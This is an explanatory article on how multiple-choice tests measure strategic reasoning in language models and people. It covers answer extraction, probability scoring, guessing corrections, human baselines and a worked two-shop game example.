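# Multiple-Choice Tests of AI Strategic Reasoning: Why They Are Used and What They Can Show

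## What a multiple-choice test of strategic reasoning consists of

A multiple-choice test gives every test-taker the same questions, each with a fixed list of answers. Strategic reasoning means choosing an action by working out what others will do, when the result depends on their choices as well as one's own, as in an auction. Each question on a multiple-choice test of strategic reasoning describes such a situation in a few lines, and the test-taker chooses which of the listed actions to take. Researchers give these tests to people and to large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

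The format comes from schools. Frederick Kelly, an American educator, devised it in 1914 because teachers' marks varied and marking took too long. In one of his questions, reprinted in Davidson's *A Short History of Standardised Tests*, children draw a line around the one animal out of cow, tiger, rat and wolf that is useful on a farm. Machine-reading researchers later used the format to test computers, notably in 2013 with MCTest, a set of 660 children's stories with four-option questions. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) traces today's broad knowledge tests back to MCTest. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) calls multiple choice the standard way to evaluate language models.

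Here is a small strategic question in this format.

> You and a rival are each about to open a shop, in North or in South. You choose at the same time, without talking. Both of you know the profits in the table, and each of you cares only about your own. Where should you open?
>
> A. North
>
> B. South

| | Rival opens in North | Rival opens in South |
|---|---|---|
| **You open in North** | you 1, rival 2 | you 3, rival 4 |
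| **You open in South** | you 6, rival 1 | you 2, rival 3 |

Test writers call the description and the question together the stem. The option they mark as correct, here North, is the key, and any option they mark as wrong is a distractor. A distractor has to look plausible. Balepur and colleagues describe it as a way of testing for misunderstandings, so a good one is an answer that someone would reach by making a particular mistake. South is a good distractor because one very natural mistake leads to it.

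A model receives all of this as text, usually after some instructions. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) publish their exact wording in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*. In a standing instruction, they cast the model as an adviser on nuclear decisions, tell it to reason and then choose exactly one option, and prescribe the format of the reply. The message that follows contains the scenario, a request to select a course of action, and the lettered options. Their questions have no answer key because they wanted to see what models tend to recommend, but the procedure is the same for a test with right answers.

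### From the model's output to a score

A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens, each a word, part of a word or a single character. Before producing each token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write next. An evaluator can therefore look for the model's answer in the finished text or in these probabilities.

Reading the answer from the reply's text requires a rule for finding the letter. The rule in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) takes the first character of the reply's first non-empty line if that character is an option letter. Otherwise, it works backwards through the lines for a letter standing alone. This works when the model replies with only a letter, but taken literally, it would record a B for a reply to the shop question that opens with "Both shops", whatever the model went on to conclude. For models that write out their reasoning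 first, *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (2026) describes a rule that takes the last explicit statement of an answer or, if there is none, the last letter standing alone.

Evaluators can avoid some of this guesswork by asking for a structured reply. Jensen and colleagues required JSON, a plain-text format with named fields, and had the model put its rationale in one field and its choice in another. Fewer than 1% of about 380,000 responses failed to parse, and the researchers went through those by hand. They also shuffled the options on every run, so each answer had to be converted back to a fixed label. In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the United States' nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. Google's model Gemini answered "Option B", which on that run was the threat to use nuclear weapons. The fixed label for that action was D, so the answer was recorded as D.

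The other approach uses the probabilities the model assigns to the options instead of its written reply. In the simplest version, the evaluator compares the probabilities of the option letters as the first token of the reply. Suppose the model gives A a probability of 0.3 and B 0.1, with the remaining 0.6 spread over other tokens. The evaluator discards the 0.6, rescales the rest to 75% and 25%, and records A.

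One can also score the full wording of each option. Raimondi, Pivi and colleagues (2026), in *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset*, a test of graduate mathematics, add up the log-probabilities of an option's tokens and divide by their number:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{j=1}^{\ell} \log p(y_j \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{j-1})$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is the option and $\ell$ is the option's length in tokens. Dividing by length keeps short options from having an automatic advantage. The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer, so there is no written reply to misread. This method requires access to the probabilities. The public interfaces that Raimondi and colleagues used for GPT-5 and other closed models did not show them, so they had those models write a number inside an answer tag. In their results table, the best open model scores 89.4% from probabilities and the best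 closed model scores 90.9% from written answers. The difference in method could easily explain a gap that small.

Rescaling probabilities creates a worse problem because it always returns an answer, even when the model gives the permitted options almost no probability. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) quoted a reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and asked the model to forecast how many readers in a hundred would get it right, choosing from 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90. The scoring used only the probabilities of those five numbers. On 118 of 120 items, the small model Qwen3-4B was about to write a letter because it was answering the quoted question first. The five numbers together had a median probability of about $10^{-15}$, but rescaling still produced a normal-looking forecast for every item. In a larger run on three models of the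 same family, such forecasts did no better than chance at predicting which questions the reader would get right. Guo and colleagues recommend checking the total probability of the permitted options before rescaling, which seems like a minimum precaution.

Accuracy is the number of answers that match the key divided by the number of questions. Coin flips would earn 50% on a test made of two-option questions like the shop one, so raw accuracy needs a correction for guessing. Tests differ in how they score replies that contain no answer. Raimondi and colleagues mark invalid output as wrong. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a game-theoretic safety test, does the same and also counts refusals as wrong; refusals made up 0.7% of responses across its 15 models and 4.6% for the model that refused most. The chain-of-thought readout in *One Bias Score, Two Factors* leaves out items with no readable answer. If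 a model gets 80 questions right and 10 wrong, and gives no readable answer to another 10, it scores 80% when the unreadable answers count as wrong and 89% when they are left out.

The program that reads a model's replies can also record an answer the model never gave. *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) is a corrected release of a game-based test. Its developers checked the raw records and found that the program had stored its own default values as the models' choices. They had also scored one game against the wrong equilibrium. If a program like that defaulted to option A, a model that ran out of space before answering the shop question would get credit for solving it.

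### Solving the two-shop game

North is the key, even though South has the higher average profit. North gives you a profit of 1 or 3, which averages 2, while South gives you 6 or 2, which averages 4. South would be the right choice if the rival picked a location by flipping a coin.

The rival has no reason to choose at random, because it earns more in South wherever you open. If you open in North, the rival earns 2 in North and 4 in South. If you open in South, it earns 1 in North and 3 in South.

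In game theory, a best response is the action that gives a player the highest payoff, given what the others do. A dominant strategy is an action that is a best response whatever the others do. South is a dominant strategy for the rival because it is the rival's best response to both North and South. You have no dominant strategy, because your best response to a rival in North is South (6 against 1) and your best response to a rival in South is North (3 against 2). Since the rival will open in South, you should open in North.

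The resulting pair, you in North and the rival in South, is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which each player's choice is a best response to the others' choices. Your profit would fall from 3 to 2 if you alone moved to South, and the rival's would fall from 4 to 2 if it alone moved to North. None of the other three pairs is a Nash equilibrium. You would prefer the outcome that pays you 6, but you can't get it given the rival's best choice.

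Let $p$ be the probability that the rival opens in North. You then earn $3 - 2p$ on average by opening in North and $2 + 4p$ by opening in South, so North is better only when $p$ is below 1/6. The answer key therefore depends on the stem's statement that the rival knows the table and cares only about its own profit. If the rival mistakenly opened in North one time in four, South would be the correct answer.

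According to *STEER* (Raman, Lundy and colleagues, 2024), a large test of economic rationality, the crucial difference between strategic decisions and other decisions under uncertainty is that the other players act on their own goals and beliefs, so a solver can't model them as random. A solver who averages the rows makes this mistake and picks the distractor.

In *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026) had four models play all 144 games with two players, two actions each and payoffs ranked from 1 to 4 without ties. The shop game is one of these if your 6 becomes a 4. They estimated how many steps ahead each model's choices appeared to look. A level-0 player picks at random, a level-1 player gives the best response to a level-0 player, and a level-2 player gives the best response to a level-1 player. In the shop game, a level-1 player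 opens in South and a level-2 player opens in North. Two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1, all from 2024, came out near level 1, as did the human players used for comparison, who had played the same games. GPT-OSS, a reasoning model (one trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers), came out at 2.07. These averages over many games don't show what any one player would do with the two shops, but they suggest that opening in South is a common mistake among people as well as models.

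### The steps behind the letter

To make a strategic decision, someone has to notice which actions are possible, model the other players, and compare how each action would turn out. They then act and, if the situation continues, revise the plan in light of what the others did. In a multiple-choice test, the grader sees only the letter of the chosen answer.

The question already lists the possible actions, so the first step is already done for the solver. A real shopkeeper might think of opening in neither place, or of phoning the rival, but the options exclude both. They may also hint at the correct answer. The solver still has to do the modelling and the comparing, which consist of smaller skills. For games with two players and two actions, Raman and colleagues break down the method used above, in which the solver deletes the rival's bad action and then looks again at their own. It requires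 reading a payoff table, keeping track of what someone else believes, finding the best response to a fixed action, and spotting an action that is never worth taking. A solver who answers South may have failed at any of these, and we can't tell which from the answer alone.

A right answer is no easier to interpret. A model could choose North because it worked through the full argument, guessed luckily or tends to pick the first option. It could also be trying to help the rival, who does better when you open in North, wherever the rival goes (2 instead of 1, or 4 instead of 3). Row-averaging leads to South, but a cautious player who fully understands the game might also choose South, because its worst payoff is 2, compared with 1 for North.

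Splitting the question into a prediction and a choice makes errors somewhat easier to diagnose. In *Reasonably reasoning AI agents can avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably* (2026), the prompt for choosing an action includes the model's own prediction of the other player's move. The model must imagine the outcome of each action given that prediction, compare the outcomes, and reply with only the chosen action. Because the prediction is recorded, an evaluator can at least distinguish a bad forecast from a bad response to a good forecast.

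Even then, two models can agree on every answer for different reasons. Ferraz and colleagues looked for these reasons in the numbers a model computes on its way to an output. In all four models, a simple classifier could tell from those numbers which action the model's own payoffs favoured against a coin-flipping opponent. It did no better than chance at telling which action the opponent's payoffs favoured, which the shop question depends on, though the information may still be there in a form such a classifier misses. The two versions of Qwen2.5, one before and one after its training to follow instructions, made almost identical choices. In the later version, each standard deviation increase in the internal signal for the favoured action went with choosing the game-theoretic answer about five percentage points more often, even after the researchers accounted for the payoffs themselves. They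 found no reliable link in the earlier version.

The last two steps hardly take place. The model acts only by writing the letter of its answer, and no shop opens. The rival never moves, so the model has no second week to discover that it misjudged the rival and change its mind.

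## Why evaluators use one fixed set of options for models and people

Listing the options takes away part of a strategist's job, as test writers know. Jensen and colleagues state that they did not intend their nuclear questions to reproduce how people use, or should use, language models. They fixed the options so that a program could score the answers, and so that they could change one part of a question while keeping the rest the same and directly compare answers from repeated runs. They add that officials facing a nuclear decision also choose from a short list. Other evaluators want models and people to answer in the same form so that their scores are comparable.

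### Grading and what it costs

When the answer key is a letter, grading means comparing two characters. Nobody has to decide whether "I'd keep away from the south side" counts as North. This saves a lot of labour. For *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) graded 800 free answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, by comparing each with a reference answer, which took about a minute per answer. At that pace, one person would need more than 6,300 hours, or about three years of full-time work, to grade the 380,000 responses that Jensen and colleagues collected.

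Multiple choice costs less than human grading, but it may not cost less than grading by a model. Chandak and colleagues compared the cost of testing 17 models with and without answer options on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 hard science questions. When there were no options, a second model judged whether each free answer meant the same as the reference answer, a method they call answer matching. Answer matching cost no more than multiple choice when the large model DeepSeek-V3 was the judge, and it cost less with the smaller Llama 4 Scout.

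Answer matching needs a second model to act as judge, which multiple choice doesn't, but the judge adds little to the cost. Most of the money goes on the replies of the models under test, and all 17 wrote longer replies when they were shown options. They typically began by solving the question as if there were no options. If their answer wasn't listed, they started again or went through the options one at a time.

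One of the questions asks for the total change in entropy when a gas doubles its volume in a reversible expansion. The reference answer is 0, because the surroundings lose as much entropy as the gas gains. Without options, Google's Gemma 3 27B calculated 2.89 joules per kelvin and stopped. The ten options include 0 but nothing close to 2.89, so a model that makes the same mistake when given the options won't find its answer among them, which may lead it to keep working.

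How far this applies to strategic questions depends on the question. The stem of the two-shop question already names both possible answers, so listing them as options should hardly lengthen the reply. An evaluator who reads the probabilities of the option letters doesn't pay for a long reply. The cost comparison also leaves out the work of preparing questions that make sense without options. On GPQA-Diamond, only 126 of the 198 questions were specific enough to answer without options and had a single right answer. Answer matching also needs a reference answer, which questions like those of Jensen and colleagues don't have. For those questions, the realistic alternative to fixed options is to have people read the replies and sort them into categories.

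### One form of answer for every subject and test-taker

A fixed set of options puts every answer in the same form, whether the question is about auctions or tank movements and whether a student or a model answers it. Yin, Xu and colleagues (2025) say they used multiple choice throughout the battlefield-reading part of *WGSR-Bench*, a test built from recorded war games, to make evaluation consistent and allow meaningful comparisons across models and human participants.

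Multiple-choice results are not necessarily on the same scale, though. Jensen and colleagues offer five options on crisis escalation, three on stopping another state's nuclear programme and two in each of their other domains. Choosing the most forceful option half the time would mean something different with five options than with two, and they sensibly report the domains separately.

### Changing one thing at a time

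Suppose an evaluator changes the 6 in the two-shop table to 60 and nothing else. The key is still North, because the rival's profits haven't changed. If a model picked South in 20% of runs before the change and 50% after it, with enough runs to rule out luck, the bigger prize caused the difference. With free-form answers, the evaluator would also have to check that the graders read both batches the same way.

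Even if evaluators know that the bigger prize caused a model to move to South, they may not know why it moved. With the bigger prize, South becomes the better choice once the chance of a rival in North passes 1 in 60, rather than 1 in 6. The model may have wrongly chosen South for its higher average, or it may have had a small, reasonable doubt about the rival.

Researchers use the same method on people in survey experiments on nuclear weapons, where respondents read scenarios that differ in one detail. Jensen and colleagues cite these experiments as a model for their own design. They put different countries into otherwise identical crises, so a difference in the answers must come from the country. They also add sentences to the prompts, and the effects of these are harder to interpret. In the crisis scenarios, a sentence saying that the state's survival is at stake always appears with one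 that mentions a nuclear strike, so the answers can't show which of the two mattered. In the other domains, every prompt contains an added sentence, so there is no version without one for comparison. The researchers acknowledge both limits. Fixed options make the answers easy to compare, but the questions must also differ in only one respect to show what caused a difference in the answers.

### Matching answers across runs

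A language model can answer the same question differently each time because it usually picks its tokens partly at random. With fixed options, an evaluator can measure how consistent the answers are by repeating the question and counting how often the model chooses each option. With open-ended answers, someone would have to judge whether they all recommend the same thing.

The count must be interpreted with care because shorter lists of options produce more agreement by chance. Five random picks all match one time in 16 when there are two options, but only one time in 625 when there are five. Jensen and colleagues, who asked every question five times, therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

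Repeated runs also matter on tests with right answers. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, gave 18 models simple problems in groups of four related prompts. The top five models got between 96% and 98% right on single tries, but averaged only 85.8% when they had to succeed every time across repeats and close variants. Two of the published examples ask for a number of coffee mugs and a list of colours, so answers can evidently be matched across runs without a list of options, as long as they are short. A list of options is a way to get a short answer to a question that would otherwise invite an essay, such as "What should this country do next?"

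### The likeness to a planning staff

Jensen and colleagues also argue that multiple-choice questions are realistic because they resemble military planning, in which planners develop several courses of action and present them to a decision-maker to compare.

Choosing from a fixed list only partly resembles real decision-making. Real advisers help to write the list, and decision-makers can send it back, ask for more information or combine two proposals. Jensen and colleagues tested how much this matters by adding "None of the above" to a sample of their questions and letting the models write their own recommendation instead. The models wrote their own in 40 of 136 responses, mostly to combine listed options or attach conditions to them.

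They rejected the list in 12 of 64 responses on crisis escalation, which had five options, and in 14 of 24 on arms control, where they could only cooperate or refuse. Those 14 responses all proposed cooperating on certain conditions. The argument from realism seems reasonable for the crisis questions but weak for arms control, because a good planning staff would give a head of state more than those two choices.

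### What a fair comparison with people requires

A human baseline is the score of a specified group of people on the same questions the model answers. When both choose from the same options, it is easy to set their scores side by side. Whether the scores are comparable depends on how the people and the model took the test, and the way the options are shown can matter a great deal.

People normally see all the options together, but many evaluators who scored options by their probability showed the model one option at a time. Borchmann (2024), in *In Case You Missed It*, points out that some questions make little sense this way. For example, when a question asks which item has the greatest mass, "puppy" is right if the other options are a chicken and a lizard but wrong if they include a horse. Borchmann used GPT-4o to sort questions from the harder part of ARC, a set of school science questions,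 and estimated that 31% of them depend on the other options in this way.

Showing the options together raised the score of Meta's Llama 3.1 70B on that half from 64% to 93%. On OpenBookQA, another science test, it raised the model's score from 48% to 89%. The best model on that test scored 96% when it saw all the options together, and people scored 92%.

Showing models all the answer options together matters most for SIQA, a test about everyday social situations. Strong models had trailed people by about 30 points, and researchers had cited the gap as evidence that language models lack social intelligence. When Borchmann did this, scores rose by up to 24 points and the best models came within 5 points of people. Most of the gap came from giving the models a harder version of the test, though the last 5 points may reflect a real deficit.

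The same problem affects comparisons between models. Meta reported 57.4% on the harder ARC questions for Llama 2 70B and 92.9% for Llama 3 70B, a gain of 35.5 points. Borchmann reran both models and concluded that Meta had switched from presenting the options separately to presenting them in a shared list between the two reports. With the shared list, the models scored 79.6% and 91.3%, a gain of about 12 points, so roughly two thirds of the reported gain came from the switch.

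Models and people also need the same information, including any hints in the instructions. SimpleBench is a test of everyday reasoning with many trick questions. Its standard prompt, which Epoch AI's *SimpleBench* page reproduces, tells the model that it always picks the most realistic answer. This hint is useful on trick questions, so people should get it too. Tools such as a calculator or web search should also be available to both groups or to neither.

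Time is harder to equalise because there is no standard way to convert a person's minutes into a model's tokens. An evaluator can only state both limits, such as the 10,000 tokens that Jensen and colleagues allowed for reasoning and answer combined. Incentives also matter, because someone who earns the same for a careless answer as for a careful one may stop reading payoff tables after the tenth. The human baseline then partly measures boredom, which paying for correct answers helps to reduce.

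Models and people should also get the same number of attempts. SimpleBench averages five runs per model, which makes the score less variable without raising it. If it gave credit whenever any of the five runs was right, people would need five tries as well.

Evaluators also need to report who the people behind a baseline were, how many took part and how widely their scores varied. The ARC-AGI puzzle tests, which aren't multiple choice, show what happens when this information is unclear. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, the leaderboard's human score of 98% on the first test came from one person who attempted all 100 tasks. On the second test, the leaderboard lists people at 100%, although the technical paper implies that the figure should be about 53%. A model that scored 60% would be far behind people by the leaderboard's figure but ahead of them by the paper's.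 ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the original baseline for the third test was the second-best person's result, which is acceptable as a target, but most people would fall short of it.

### How much nine people can establish

SimpleBench has 213 questions with six options each, and its human baseline is 83.7%. When the test came out, the best model was OpenAI's o1-preview, with 41.7%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro later led the leaderboard with 76.4%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took the lead in June 2026 with 81.9%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter. *SimpleBench* (2026), a snapshot of the leaderboard by the browser company Tabbit, shows that by 8 September Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%. On the SimpleBench site, the words "Still Surpasses" are now crossed out in the old heading about human reasoning and frontier models.

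The baseline comes from nine native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, who answered 25 randomly chosen questions each. That makes 225 answers. If they were 225 independent draws, the standard error would be

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.837 \times 0.163}{225}} \approx 0.025$$

and the 95% margin of error would be about 4.8 points either way, from 78.9% to 88.5%.

But answers from one person aren't independent, since someone who reads carefully does so on all 25 questions. To say something about people in general, it's safer to treat the baseline as the average of nine scores. The margin then depends on $s$, the standard deviation of those scores:

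$$\text{margin} = 2.31 \times \frac{s}{\sqrt{9}} \approx 0.77\,s$$

The factor 2.31 is the usual multiplier for a 95% margin with nine values. Even if all nine people had equal ability, their scores on 25 questions would vary by luck with a standard deviation of about 7.4 points, which gives a margin of 5.7 points. If people also differ in ability and $s$ is 10 points, the margin is 7.7 points, and the average for people like these could plausibly be from 76% to 91%.

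On these figures, o1-preview was clearly worse than people, and Gemini 3 Pro, 7.3 points below the baseline, probably was too. Later, Claude Fable 5 scored 1.8 points below the baseline and Claude Fable 5.1 scored 2.9 points above it, but with only nine people, those gaps are too small to show whether either model is above or below the human average. With a standard deviation of 10 points, it would take about fifty people to reduce the margin of error to 2.9 points. Fifty similar volunteers would give a more precise average, but only for volunteers of that kind.

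SimpleBench now also has an open-ended leaderboard. The human score of 83.7% comes from the multiple-choice version, so comparing models with people on the open-ended version requires testing people without the options.

Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers. They explain that experts can disagree sharply about nuclear policy, so a useful baseline would need responses from a wide range of people. They recommend collecting expert answers in future work. On such questions, the spread of answers would probably be more informative than the average.

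### When ordinary players beat the models and when they don't

WGSR-Bench has a much larger human sample, about 150 volunteers at several skill levels. Its questions come from a Chinese war-gaming platform with more than 400,000 recorded battles. On the part that tests reading the battlefield, people averaged 79.9 and the best model scored 58.2. The other two parts, modelling the opponent and working out a policy, compare models with separate tiers of players, and the ordinary players' standing differs greatly between the two.

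| Opponent modelling | Score | Policy generation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professional players | 85.7 | Elite players | 92.3 |
| Elite players | 85.5 | Expert players | 80.7 |
| General players | 77.9 | GPT-4.1 | 60.0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 49.1 | Claude 3.7 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3 | 47.9 | Qwen 2.5 VL | 51.1 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 45.9 | Average players | 45.0 |
| | | Gemini 2.5 | 30.0 |

Ordinary players beat every model by at least 28 points at opponent modelling, far more than sampling error could explain, but lose to three of the four models at policy generation. Yin and colleagues conclude that models have overtaken ordinary players in basic strategic thinking.

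That may be true, but the two parts differ too much to be sure. No model appears in both. The policy part also includes free-form plans, which a model grades for qualities such as logical consistency, clarity and completeness. Chatbots usually write clear and complete plans, while a decent player may write only one line. The grader is a version of Qwen 2.5 VL, which is also a contestant and ranks above the average players in the table. The human procedure for this part also included a slide presentation, several rounds of play in which participants saw the results of their decisions, and a written analysis afterwards. Playing first should have helped the players, if anything, but having to write about it may well have hurt them.

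The comparison on opponent modelling is more convincing, at least for the models in the table. Those models date from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform.

### Equal scores, different thinking

A model and a group of people with the same score may have reached their answers in quite different ways. In one opponent-modelling task, for example, they had to infer from a player's moves whether that player was after long-term or short-term rewards. DeepSeek R1 and the professional players scored about the same on players seeking long-term rewards (84.0 and 83.3), but on players seeking short-term rewards, DeepSeek R1 scored only 45.2 while the professionals scored 87.8.

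A test with only the first kind of item would have shown a tie. Together, the two results suggest that the model tended to give long-term planning as its answer whatever the moves were, so it scored well when that answer was correct. Yin and colleagues also suspect this kind of bias and attribute it to the models' training.

Total scores can hide differences in which questions a model and a person get right. If each gets 80 questions out of 100 right, they may have as few as 60 of those right answers in common. Comparing them question by question is therefore more informative, but it requires several people per question. SimpleBench's 225 human answers cover all 213 questions, so at least 201 questions have only one human answer. If that answer is wrong, evaluators can't tell whether the question is hard for people or the person made a careless mistake.

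## How much of a score can come from guessing

A test's chance level is the average score of someone who picks answers at random. For two-option questions like the two-shop one, it is 50%. If every question has $k$ options, the chance level is $1/k$. If the number of options varies, it is the average of $1/k$ over the questions, which is how *A System 1 Decision Model for Medical Multiple-Choice Questions* (2026) defines it.

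Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share $p$ of the questions and picks at random on the rest. It gets the first group right, plus one in $k$ of the others, so its expected accuracy is

$$A = p + \frac{1-p}{k}$$

Solving for $p$ gives the standard correction for guessing:

$$p = \frac{kA - 1}{k - 1}$$

The corrected score is 0 at the chance level and 1 when every answer is correct. A raw 70% becomes 60% on a four-option test but only 40% on a two-option test. *FactoryBench* (2026), a test of how well models understand industrial machines, uses the correction because a raw score of 50% is no better than guessing where chance is 1/2, but is twice the chance level where chance is 1/4.

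When the number of options varies, the chance level $c$ replaces $1/k$, and the correction becomes $(A-c)/(1-c)$. Epoch AI gives the score for random guessing on DTBench, a decision theory test, as 40%. A raw score of 70% on that test becomes 30/60, or 50%. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports a raw score of 98% for Claude Fable 5, which becomes about 97%. The correction therefore lowers the scores of middling models much more than those of the best models.

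Evaluators can also correct each question separately and average the results, as *MuseBench* (2026), a test about audiovisual art, does. *STEER-ME* (2025), a test of economic reasoning, does the same by giving 1 point for a right answer and $-1/(k-1)$ for a wrong one on a question with $k$ options. This method and the overall correction can give different scores, so evaluators should say which one they used. Suppose a test has four questions with two options and six with three, which also gives a chance level of 40%. A model that gets three wrong has a raw score of 70%, or 50% after the overall correction. Corrected question by question, its score is 40% if all three errors were on two-option questions and 55% if they were on three-option ones, because a wrong answer loses a full point on the first kind and half a point on the second.

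### How far luck can carry a guesser

The chance level is only an average. On $n$ questions, the number a random picker gets right has a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{n \cdot \frac{1}{k}\left(1-\frac{1}{k}\right)}$$

Random guessing on 100 four-option questions gives a mean score of 25 with a standard deviation of about 4.3, so roughly 95% of guessers score between 17 and 33. A model that scores 30 may therefore have guessed every answer. If twenty models guess every answer, the best of them will score about 33 on average, which could be mistaken for modest ability on a leaderboard.

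The correction magnifies this luck because it multiplies every difference between raw scores by $k/(k-1)$. A pure guesser's corrected score on 100 questions has a standard deviation of 5.8 points with four options and 10 points with two. A two-option test therefore needs 300 questions to match the precision of 100 four-option questions. Strategic tests often offer only two or three actions, so they need more questions than four-option tests to be equally precise.

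### Solvers who half know the answer

In *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, Lord (1974) called the assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random "usually totally implausible". People can often rule out some of the options. A solver who eliminates two of four options on every question and guesses between the other two scores 50% on average without knowing any of the answers. The correction for guessing lowers that to 33%, as if the solver knew a third of the answers.

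Elimination is a particular problem in strategic questions because solvers can often rule out the weak options without reasoning strategically. Suppose the shop question had a third option, to open no shop and earn nothing. Every profit in the table is at least 1, so anyone can reject this option without considering the rival. Adding it lowers the official chance level from 50% to 33%, but a solver who rejects it and guesses between the other two still gets half of such questions right on average. That solver's corrected score is 25%, despite using no strategic reasoning. To make guessing less successful, a test writer has to add options that someone might actually choose.

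When a question has only two options, a model that can rule out the wrong one gets full marks with partial knowledge. It gets the same marks whether its reason for rejecting South is good or bad.

Wrong beliefs, unlike lucky guesses, lower scores. According to *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980), misinformation always leads to a lower expected score than complete ignorance. A solver who averages the rows always answers South, so it scores 0% on copies of the shop question, where a coin-flipper would average 50%. On a test where averaging gives the correct answer half the time, the same solver scores 50%, which is indistinguishable from guessing even though its answers aren't random. The correction for guessing can also be too harsh. A model that properly solves 60% of two-option questions and is misled by the distractor on the other 40% gets a corrected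 score of 20%, because the formula subtracts 40 percentage points for lucky guesses it never made.

There is direct evidence that models' wrong answers aren't random. *Every Wrong Answer Counts* (Fei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) estimated the ability of 189 models from 31,554 questions, then repeated the estimate using only the wrong answers. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.94. Random errors couldn't have produced such a close match. On one science question whose correct answer is the Sun, for example, models with partial knowledge tended to choose Saturn. The models answered without writing out any reasoning, so the pattern may differ for reasoning models.

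### Penalties and "I don't know"

Some exams try to discourage guessing by subtracting $1/(k-1)$ points for each wrong answer, where $k$ is the number of options, and nothing for a blank. On a four-option question, a random guess then gains a point one time in four and loses a third of a point three times in four, for an average of zero. *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests* (Frary, 1988) gives the example of a 50-question test with five options per question, on which someone with 25 right, 12 wrong and 13 blank scores $25 - 12/4 = 22$.

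If no model leaves a blank, deducting points for wrong answers is the same correction as before and can't change the ranking. Models nearly always answer, so deducting points afterwards doesn't reduce guessing. For the penalty to reduce it, the prompt has to state the penalty and allow blank answers.

The main objection to penalties is that they favor people who are willing to guess. In another of Frary's examples, someone can rule out one option on each of 15 four-option questions. Guessing among the rest gains them 1⅔ points on average, while an equally knowledgeable but timid person who leaves blanks gains nothing. A lucky guesser also keeps the points. Balepur and colleagues still recommend penalties for models. They think it is fine to put models under stress, and argue that penalties reward a model for skipping questions beyond its knowledge. But penalties may do little to make scores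 more accurate on a long test. In the simulations behind *Efficient Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests*, scoring without penalties was efficient only above about 80 questions, and many tests for models are longer.

An "I don't know" option makes the blank explicit. *The effect of a ‘don't know’ option on test scores* (1999) compared scoring with and without one on true–false medical tests, after earlier comparisons had given conflicting results. In theory, a solver should never need it under the usual penalty. If $q$ is the probability that its best answer is right, it expects to earn

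$$q - \frac{1-q}{k-1}$$

which is positive whenever $q$ is above $1/k$. The best of $k$ options can't have a probability below $1/k$, so answering is never worse on average than abstaining. People who abstain are being cautious, or have misread the rule.

A bigger penalty makes abstaining worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, a solver should answer only when it is at least 75% sure. The score then measures both how well the solver reasons and how well it judges its own confidence, so two models with equal strategic skill can get very different scores.

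The wording of the option also matters. "Not enough information", which appears in a sample question in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), is a claim about the situation that can be right or wrong, whereas "I don't know" only describes the solver. A strategic test could reasonably include both.

### Asking again

Repeated runs catch lucky guesses without asking the model to skip questions. A model guessing at random has a 1 in 32 chance of getting a two-option question right five times out of five. In *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks*, Cavalin, Sanctos and colleagues (2025) also reordered the options, paired the correct answer with one distractor at a time, and replaced a distractor with "none of the above", which produced 26 versions of each five-option medical question. GPT-4o's accuracy fell by at least 10 points when they counted only questions it got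 right in every version.

Not all of those 10 points came from guessing. A solver with a 90% chance of being right on each independent run gets all five runs right 59% of the time, but all 26 right only 6% of the time. Requiring a perfect record measures reliability, which is useful to know but isn't the same as removing luck.

Repeating a question also won't reveal a consistent mistake, or a consistent bad habit that happens to produce the correct answer. Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models questions from the American law school admission test five times each, and concluded that the strongest models typically repeat a wrong answer in all five runs, but the counts are more mixed. On 1,037 older questions, taking the majority answer corrected 18 of GPT-5's roughly 28 first-run errors but only 9 of DeepSeek-R1's roughly 30. The mix of chance errors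 and errors that recur every time depends on the model.

### The guessing parameter in item response theory

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that estimate the ability of test-takers and the properties of questions from the same set of answers. The three-parameter version, as Li, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation*, write it, gives the probability that a test-taker of ability $\theta$ gets question $i$ right:

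$$P_i(\theta) = c_i + \frac{1-c_i}{1+e^{-a_i(\theta-b_i)}}$$

The guessing parameter $c_i$ is the probability that someone with very little ability answers correctly. The difficulty $b_i$ is the ability at which the probability of a right answer is halfway between $c_i$ and 1. The discrimination $a_i$ sets how steeply the probability rises around that point, so a question with a high value separates stronger from weaker test-takers sharply. If $c_i$ is 0.5, a solver whose ability equals the difficulty has a 75% chance of being right.

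This is the know-or-guess formula, except that the share known depends on the solver and the question, and each question has its own chance level. If one distractor is obviously wrong, it can show up in the data as a chance level above $1/k$.

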